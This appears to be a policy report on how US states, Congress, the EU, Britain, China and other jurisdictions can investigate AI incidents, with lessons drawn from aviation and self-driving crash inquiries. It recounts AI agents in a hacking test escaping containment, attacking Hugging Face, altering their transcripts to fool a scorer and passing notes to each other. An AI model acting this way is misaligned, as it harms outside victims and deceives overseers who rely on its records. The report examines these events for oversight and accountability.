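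The legal basis is also narrow, because Alabama relied solely on a consumer protection law. The Next Web notes that none of the 16 requests mentions consumers in Alabama. The subpoena states no penalty for refusing. OpenAI had until September 14 to respond, and could have asked a court to limit requests that went so far beyond the state's consumers.

California and Delaware may have a stronger legal basis to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on October 1. The subpoena is part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Delaware has also served a subpoena, a year after approving the company's conversion to a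 for-profit structure. Both states negotiated safety commitments with OpenAI during that restructuring, so they can investigate whether the company kept those commitments as well as whether it misled consumers.

An attorney general can publish findings, but these inquiries often end in a settlement that reveals little of the evidence. Separate investigations may also duplicate each other. A coalition of 42 states had subpoenaed OpenAI in June, before the incident. If states cooperated in the same way on the July evidence, they could share the cost of specialists and avoid reading the same transcripts several times.

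### What the state AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three state laws on incidents involving the most advanced models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
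- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

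A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews them and publishes an anonymised annual summary. The law does not let the office demand transcripts or question staff. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. These reach $1 million per violation and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

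New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, broadly follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties, as in California, and has separate powers to subpoena companies suspected of repeated illegal conduct.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own incident procedures, and might notice that warnings never reach the people in charge. But an annual audit could come many months after an incident, by which time the company may have deleted the logs. California has added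 a law that provides for state-designated organisations to assess new models by 2028, and another that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. These laws could eventually produce a supply of qualified investigators.

### Would an incident in internal testing count?

SB 53 does not exempt internal testing, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack meets any of the four definitions. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third. The known damage falls far short of the catastrophic threshold in the second.

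A regulator could argue that the incident qualifies on the remaining ground, deception. Some agents altered their own transcripts to fool a scorer that they believed would check their work, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that no such scorer existed, and that the alterations were crude and did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Both readings seem reasonable. But it would be odd if the state's right to be told about the attack depended on the altered transcripts rather than the break-in.

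SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the public might not learn whether OpenAI had filed one. The exemption may encourage companies to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how developers interpret the definitions, at least until the annual summaries appear.

### Who protects a whistleblower?

An employee may know about an incident before any authority does. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give at least monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform senior leaders every quarter.

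These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who noticed agents leaving each other notes might not. However, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law. New York employees can rely on their state's general whistleblower law, which covers substantial dangers to public health or safety.

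Even a channel that works as intended can be slow. If someone at OpenAI had used one on May 26, when an internal team had seen the message board, the first monthly update would have been due around June 26, the day agents took control of the package server.

Alabama's subpoena requests the name of every OpenAI employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. For an investigator, this is one of the subpoena's most useful requests, because it leads directly to people who saw a problem coming. But some of them may have spoken up on the understanding that only colleagues would know. The 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing, and The Next Web sees the two requests as complementary. They would fit together better if the state let employees decide whether to be named.

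Federal law protects whistleblowers in particular fields, such as securities, but has no general rule for private-sector employees who report AI dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would create one.

### Four bills in Congress

None of the four main federal bills on AI incidents had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to introduce it again.

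| Bill | Duty to report | What it adds for investigators | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | To Commerce within seven days of discovery | Follow-up reports, which Commerce may share with police and intelligence agencies | None in the sponsor's summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Mandatory | Developers must preserve forensic records | Federal officials can order a slowdown or shutdown |
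| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | To a new Commerce office within 72 hours | No subpoenas or other investigative powers | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Secure AI Development Act (2026) | Voluntary, to the standards agency NIST | NIST identifies causal factors from what it receives | Developers give the National Security Agency access before public release |

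The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a wide range of events, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The July attack would therefore probably qualify if Commerce had designated the model as dangerous enough. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran), but the developer would still write the report.

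Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require companies to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. This is the most useful provision for investigators in any of the four bills, because an investigator with a subpoena can repeat a request but cannot recover data from a machine that the company has wiped.

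The FRONTIER Act would go furthest in defining what a company must report. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was harmed, so an escape from a sandbox would probably be enough. The report would need to include only the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill would also override state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still apply their general laws. Alabama, using its consumer protection law, might then have a better chance of seeing the evidence than the federal government, which would receive the incident report.

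The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that had whistleblower protections for the whole industry. The bill omits them, although it would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could therefore report an escape to the government and have no protection under the bill against being fired for it.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write best practices. The board would not investigate incidents. NIST's director would look for their causes, working from voluntary reports, and would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Like the existing incident databases, NIST could not demand the transcripts.

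The bill's strongest power also would not have applied to the July attack. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market, but OpenAI's persistent research model, which did most of the damage, was never put on the market.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the countdown starts early enough. If the countdown had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a report would have been due on July 23 under a 72-hour rule, July 27 under a seven-day rule and August 4 under California's rule, all after OpenAI's public announcement. If the countdown had started with the server takeover on July 5, the 72-hour report would have been due on July 8, three days before agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and the seven-day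 report on July 12, in the middle of the attack. An early report could have prevented the break-in only if the office receiving it had the staff to understand it and the power to ask for more information.

### Bodies and powers

| Body | What brings it in | What it can compel | What it lacks | After the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department | A suspected crime | Documents, testimony and, with a warrant, entry and seizure | A duty to explain or publish causes | Received Hugging Face's report |
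| CISA | A cyber incident, especially in critical infrastructure | Some incident reports, by subpoena if necessary | Clear authority over AI developers | A senator asked OpenAI to give cybersecurity agencies access |
| Commerce and CAISI | Voluntary testing; export controls | Export records and inspections | Power to demand evidence about an AI accident | The White House promoted a voluntary framework |
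| FTC | Deceptive or unfair practices; industry studies | Documents, written answers, testimony and special reports | Power to enter premises; a safety mandate | Reportedly investigating several developers |
| Industry regulators | Failure of a product or business they oversee | Varies; some can inspect premises | Authority over most developers' internal tests | No regulator was clearly responsible |
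| Congress | A vote or a chair's decision | Documents and sworn testimony, by subpoena | Technical staff; quick enforcement | Hawley's 16 questions; METR's testimony |
| State attorneys general | Suspected breaches of state law | Documents and answers; testimony in many states | Technical staff; reach beyond state law | Subpoenas from Alabama, California and Delaware |
| State offices that receive AI incident reports | A critical safety incident | A short report from the developer | In California, power to demand the underlying evidence | California's law may not have required a report; New York's was not yet in force |

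## Who has the power in Europe and elsewhere, and what happens when an incident crosses borders?

A European Union law written partly for advanced AI models lets officials demand information from a developer, test the model themselves, and fine the company if it refuses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained these powers on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. It is now using them for the first time, on companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a model that a company was only testing. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, while Chinese and South Korean officials have legal powers to inspect. None of these governments can easily obtain evidence held in another country.

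### Two duties to report

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models that many systems are built on. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. A company that puts one on the EU market must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

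- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it meets the duty.

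| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

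OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under the Code's five-day limit a first report would have been due by July 25. If the takeover of the package server was itself a serious breach, the five days ran from July 5 to July 10, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The Code also requires companies to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include any related near misses. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

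Both sets of rules protect some evidence. Companies that follow the Code keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Under Article 73, a company must investigate without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. This restriction applies to investigations rather than emergency containment, so it would probably not have stopped OpenAI from wiping compromised machines during an attack.

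Of the two duties, only the one in Article 55 has much effect today. It has applied since August 2025. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but for now it binds few companies, if any, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

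### What the Commission can compel

The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model. They can demand access to it, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. METR and Redwood had no such right at OpenAI and were never able to run the research model.

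The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the main rules, so a company risks more by leaving something out of a formal reply than out of a blog post.

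Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that does not comply. This largely supports *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026), which says that the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), said that it cannot. He also doubted that a ban would matter much if people could still reach the model online, which is a fair concern.

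The Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices or question its staff under oath. To find out why OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue, the Commission would depend on the company's written answers. National authorities will have stronger powers over high-risk systems once the rules for those systems apply. They will be able to inspect premises without notice and demand training data and sometimes source code.

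The AI Office also has to interpret whatever it receives. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can prompt an evaluation by formally alerting it to a systemic risk. The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk as a member of the panel. He is one of the three outside researchers who studied the July transcripts, so he knows better than almost anyone what to ask OpenAI, though his agreement with the company presumably limits what he can tell the Commission.

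### The first test of the powers

By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. The requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

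Members of the scientific panel then contributed questions about the summer's incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that officials asked the two companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The replies, which the Commission has not published, could fill two of the largest gaps in the public account, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded both the wider pattern and the adequacy of the company's fixes.

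Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

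### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. On a plain reading, this covers the research model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never released. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face.

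Others argue that the exemption ends when the model gets outside its test environment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU, such as the company's own staff there, use its output. Under that argument, though, a model still only being tested could remain exempt.

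The Commission's case is probably stronger if it does not depend on the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in Anthropic's tests. If either was already on the EU market at the time, an exemption for work before release would not obviously cover it. The Commission could also ask whether the incidents exposed a failure to assess risks properly, an argument Bloomberg's sources described. Another obstacle is that the July attack took place before the Commission could enforce these rules.

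Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover escapes. He seems right, because the exemption is meant to let companies experiment without paperwork while any harm stays in the laboratory, and that purpose no longer applies once an agent attacks someone outside. But a court may decide that only lawmakers can change the wording.

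### Britain relies on cooperation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could investigate its own incident in July because it had the transcripts, but it could not have demanded transcripts from a company. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, and AISI had no power to require it.

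In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The gaps include having no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The committee also points out that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

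Some older British powers would help with particular incidents. If an incident involves personal data, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can demand information and search premises with a warrant. Police can investigate computer crimes linked to Britain. Neither could require a developer to explain its model's training simply because an agent had behaved dangerously.

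Ministers have not committed to a new law. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about the summer's incidents in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), and two weeks later wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was more sceptical in December, when he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic withheld a model from AISI when Britain had no such law, so choosing not to legislate does not guarantee access, though companies might well delay a release to avoid a demanding law.

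The committee has since tried to get evidence itself. On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, repeating the company's earlier reason that the missing material could help rival developers. White accepted, however, that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

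Byrne's second request avoids much of the company's stated objection, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic might still worry about leaks. House of Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they can do little to enforce an order against a company whose records and executives are abroad. In 2018 another committee got around this because an American software executive happened to be visiting London with internal Facebook documents, which it ordered him to hand over.

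### China and South Korea

China's cybersecurity rules, which are not specific to AI, set some of the shortest reporting deadlines in the world. Since November 2025, most organisations that run computer networks in China have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. The first report must give a preliminary view of the cause and describe what the organisation has done to protect the scene. The organisation then has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a fuller review of its causes and who was responsible.

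Four hours is useful for warning others but far too short for finding a cause. OpenAI took about a day to connect its agents with Hugging Face, even after its responders had started looking in the right place. The rules also apply only once an organisation recognises the event as a cybersecurity incident. An AI system that gave thousands of patients bad medical advice without any intrusion might not qualify.

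China's 2023 rules on generative AI give officials more direct power to investigate. Companies must cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and provide technical support. But the rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. An accident in a Chinese company's internal test could therefore raise much the same question as the EU's research exemption. Chinese police and security agencies do, however, have wide powers under other laws.

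In China, a central government team investigates any industrial accident that kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100 or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. If an AI system caused an explosion at a chemical plant, such a team could investigate it. The team would also decide who was responsible and recommend punishments, which could make engineers less candid.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most computationally demanding systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and it lets officials demand documents and enter business premises to investigate suspected violations. The Commission has no power to enter premises when it investigates general-purpose models. However, South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.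 A large developer might rather pay the fine than disclose an embarrassing document, though refusing would also risk its reputation and its standing with the government.

### Four countries and one incident

The July attack was relatively simple geographically, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are all American companies. MLex reported that OpenAI's models also targeted a German website, in an incident that came to light around the end of August. A serious accident could easily involve more than two countries.

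In a hypothetical example, a freight company in Brazil uses an AI agent to manage refrigerated cargo. The agent relies on an American developer's model running in a Finnish data centre. The agent misreads a maintenance notice and switches off the cooling at a port in India, ruining several million doses of vaccine.

| Country | Basis for investigating | Evidence within reach | Main evidence held elsewhere |
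|---|---|---|---|
| India | The harm happened there | The port's control systems, the ruined vaccines, local witnesses | The agent's transcript and the model |
| Brazil | The company using the agent is there | The agent's instructions and permissions, company staff | The model's training records |
| Finland | The computers are there | Server logs and perhaps stored transcripts | The reasons behind decisions made in Brazil and the United States |
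| United States | The developer is there | Model weights, training data, the developer's staff | The port's records |

All four could open inquiries if they suspected a breach of their own laws. International law accepts claims to jurisdiction based on where people acted, where the harm occurred and the nationality of those involved, but does not rank them. In aviation, a treaty gives the lead to the country where the aircraft crashed. AI has no equivalent, so the governments would have to negotiate or run separate inquiries. India would have the strongest reason to investigate, but the United States could most easily compel the developer to cooperate.

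The EU might have less authority here than the data centre's location in Finland suggests, because hosting the computers there is not enough for the AI Act to apply. The Act covers companies that put AI on the EU market, users located in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. If the developer also sold the model in Europe, the Commission could ask about its risk assessment. The Act also requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU who must answer the AI Office's requests. But the Commission would be investigating whether the developer complied with EU rules, and would consider the ruined vaccines only as evidence of that.

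### How evidence moves between countries

The traditional way to get evidence from another country is a treaty request from one justice ministry to the other, which is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A developer that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have lost the evidence long before the request reached it, unless someone had told it to keep them.

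The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime deals with part of this problem. A member country can ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting country prepares a full request. Members also run 24-hour contact points. The United States, Brazil and Finland belong to the convention. India is not a member, so its investigators would have to rely on other agreements or voluntary cooperation.

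Newer arrangements are faster but cover fewer cases. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require a company within their jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad, so the server's location in Finland would not stop them. Britain can send some orders directly to American technology companies under an agreement with the United States. But it cannot use the agreement to target American companies or people in the United States, which rules out most requests for an American developer's own test records.

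Since August 2026, EU prosecutors have been able to order certain online services operating in the EU to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These rules are mainly for obtaining users' messages and files. They could help investigators get the contents of an outside storage account like the one OpenAI's agents used, but they do not clearly cover a developer's training data.

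All these routes serve criminal investigations, so safety investigators generally cannot use them. Regulators can share information under their own agreements, and the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Without an agreement, the quickest route may be for the companies to share evidence directly. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on July 20 without a treaty, but both wanted to stop the damage and neither was yet defending a lawsuit.

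Some laws block such exchanges. China forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. Governments may also refuse to let a model's weights leave the country, because anyone who obtained them could run the model. A foreign team might then have to work at the developer's offices, or send its tests to be run there and trust the host country to run them properly.

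### What the OECD and the AI institutes offer

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, covering details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. If India, Brazil, Finland and the United States all used it, they could recognise sooner that four reports described the same event, and compare it with similar ones elsewhere. However, the framework is voluntary, and a completed form is a summary that does not give anyone access to the transcript or oblige a country to investigate.

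A network of government AI institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its members have run joint tests of AI models and compared their methods. That experience would help if several countries had to agree on how to rerun a model after an accident, since teams using different settings could get different results. But the network cannot send investigators on its own authority or compel a company to cooperate, and China is not a member.

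The British committee is collecting evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety and security, which it wants Britain to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. A convention could settle who leads an investigation and how quickly countries must preserve evidence for each other. It would cover most of the leading developers only if both the United States and China joined.

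## What do aviation and other investigation bodies show?

When an airliner crashes in the United States, it is already settled that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, will lead the investigation. It can compel evidence, and it publishes its findings. Advocates of better AI investigations often point to the NTSB as a model, and it has already reconstructed a fatal failure of experimental driving software. Other inquiries into automated systems have had more trouble. Regulators investigating a 2023 robotaxi crash did not at first learn the most serious facts, and experts still dispute what caused a 2010 stock market crash. A federal board meant to do for cybersecurity what the NTSB does for transport lost all its members in the middle of an inquiry.

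### How the NTSB works

From 1926 the Commerce Department investigated American air crashes while also promoting the aviation industry, which gave it a reason to be lenient with the airlines. Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also housed the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A law of January 1975 made the NTSB fully independent, because its investigators may have to criticise the regulators. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them, according to Fortune's *The NTSB will investigate the Washington D.C. plane crash. Here’s how* (2025). This does not protect them completely, as President Trump removed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

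The NTSB has all the powers that an AI investigator would need. It can demand documents, enter premises, secure evidence, subpoena witnesses to testify under oath, and publish without anyone's consent. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, its inquiries into air, road, rail and pipeline accidents take priority over those of any other federal agency. Other agencies can take part but have no say in determining probable cause. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the FBI takes the lead, but the NTSB can continue its own work. After the July attack on Hugging Face, senators and several state attorneys general sought answers from OpenAI, with no rule about who had priority.

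These powers cover only transport. If an AI agent derailed a train, the NTSB could investigate the agent, but it has no authority over a break-in at a software company.

The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot keep an expert on every engine and autopilot, so it brings in experts from companies under what it calls the party system. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the NTSB chooses which organisations may join an investigation, except for the FAA, which joins automatically. An aircraft maker can send engineers but not lawyers, and the engineers report to the NTSB. They help gather facts and check the factual reports for errors. They take no part in the analysis, but their company can submit its own view of the cause, which the NTSB puts in a public file.

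The outside investigators at OpenAI last summer worked on the company's terms. Under the NTSB's party system, OpenAI would still have supplied the people who understood its logs, but the NTSB would have set the terms. The NTSB enforces those terms. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because Tesla had published its own account of the evidence, although Tesla said it had already decided to leave.

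AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* lists complaints that the NTSB excludes victims' families and their lawyers, misses some contributing causes and blames pilots too often. A manufacturer's engineers see the evidence as it comes in, but the people suing the manufacturer do not.

The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within a few weeks and tries to finish its investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to Congress and send an update every 90 days. The law bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages, but courts have generally admitted the factual parts, according to the law firm CSH Law. Victims can therefore use the investigators' factual findings without the board having to judge who was at fault.

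The board also cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, as Airways points out. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but can reject them. This lack of authority keeps the NTSB from becoming a second regulator with its own rules to defend. It also means that a company or agency can ignore the recommendations if it doesn't mind the publicity.

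### Flight recorders and the treaty rules

Newer American airliners carry two recorders. One stores at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other records cockpit sound. The NTSB reads them in its own laboratory, which processed 529 recording devices in fiscal 2025, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. Regulators specify what a recorder must store and how much heat and force it must survive, so investigators know before they reach the wreckage what data should exist.

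Even so, they sometimes lose evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet over Oregon. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder. It kept only two hours of sound, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year Congress passed a law requiring 25 hours. Anyone designing logs for AI agents also has to decide how long to keep them.

When an air accident involves several countries, the treaty rules in Annex 13 give the lead to the country where the aircraft crashed, which can hand the investigation to another country. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative to examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and the final one, if possible, within a year. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, India would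 lead the inquiry in the invented case of the vaccines ruined at an Indian port. The United States would have a right to take part and could bring the developer's engineers as advisers.

Annex 13 determines which country leads an investigation, but the investigators may still disagree. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the March 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The NTSB took part because Boeing had designed the aircraft in the United States. The NTSB agreed that the software had contributed to the crash but thought the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's actions. When Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of its final report, which had taken 45 months, the NTSB published them itself. Both sides had examined the same evidence, so readers could at least see the disagreement.

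### Uber: six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to reconstruct what the software did. In the table, lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

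| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the software assumed was standing still |
| 4.2 | The software classified her as a vehicle, again standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
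| 1.5 | It returned to "unknown object", now partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, judged the situation an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the car sounded an alarm and began to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk (Streetsblog USA, 2019).

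IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* discusses the pause, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added it to stop the car from braking at false alarms. The company had also ruled out emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, which is ample room to stop. With 1.2 seconds left, the car had less than 80 feet, which was too short to stop in, but hard braking would have made the impact much slower.

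The investigation also shows how preliminary findings can change. The NTSB's first report, issued two months after the crash, gave no probable cause. It said that the software first identified Herzberg as an unknown object and decided 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, according to Fortune (2018). The final report, issued 20 months after the crash, corrected both details.

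The NTSB also examined how Uber ran its tests. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the footage, and when investigators asked for records of its checks on phone use, it had none. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It traced those failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, called the errors of car and operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics (2019).

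Although the board named the operator first, it addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal highway safety agency and the association of state motor vehicle officials, all of which could change how companies test such cars. Prosecutors considered criminal liability instead. They decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

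The findings about Uber's organisation transfer best to AI investigations. METR and Redwood could not examine staff decisions at OpenAI, whereas an NTSB with authority over AI would have begun asking about them in the first week. The table would be harder to reproduce, because Uber's software sorted objects into a few named categories and logged each choice, while an agent built on a language model has no such list.

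### Cruise: the part nobody mentioned

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

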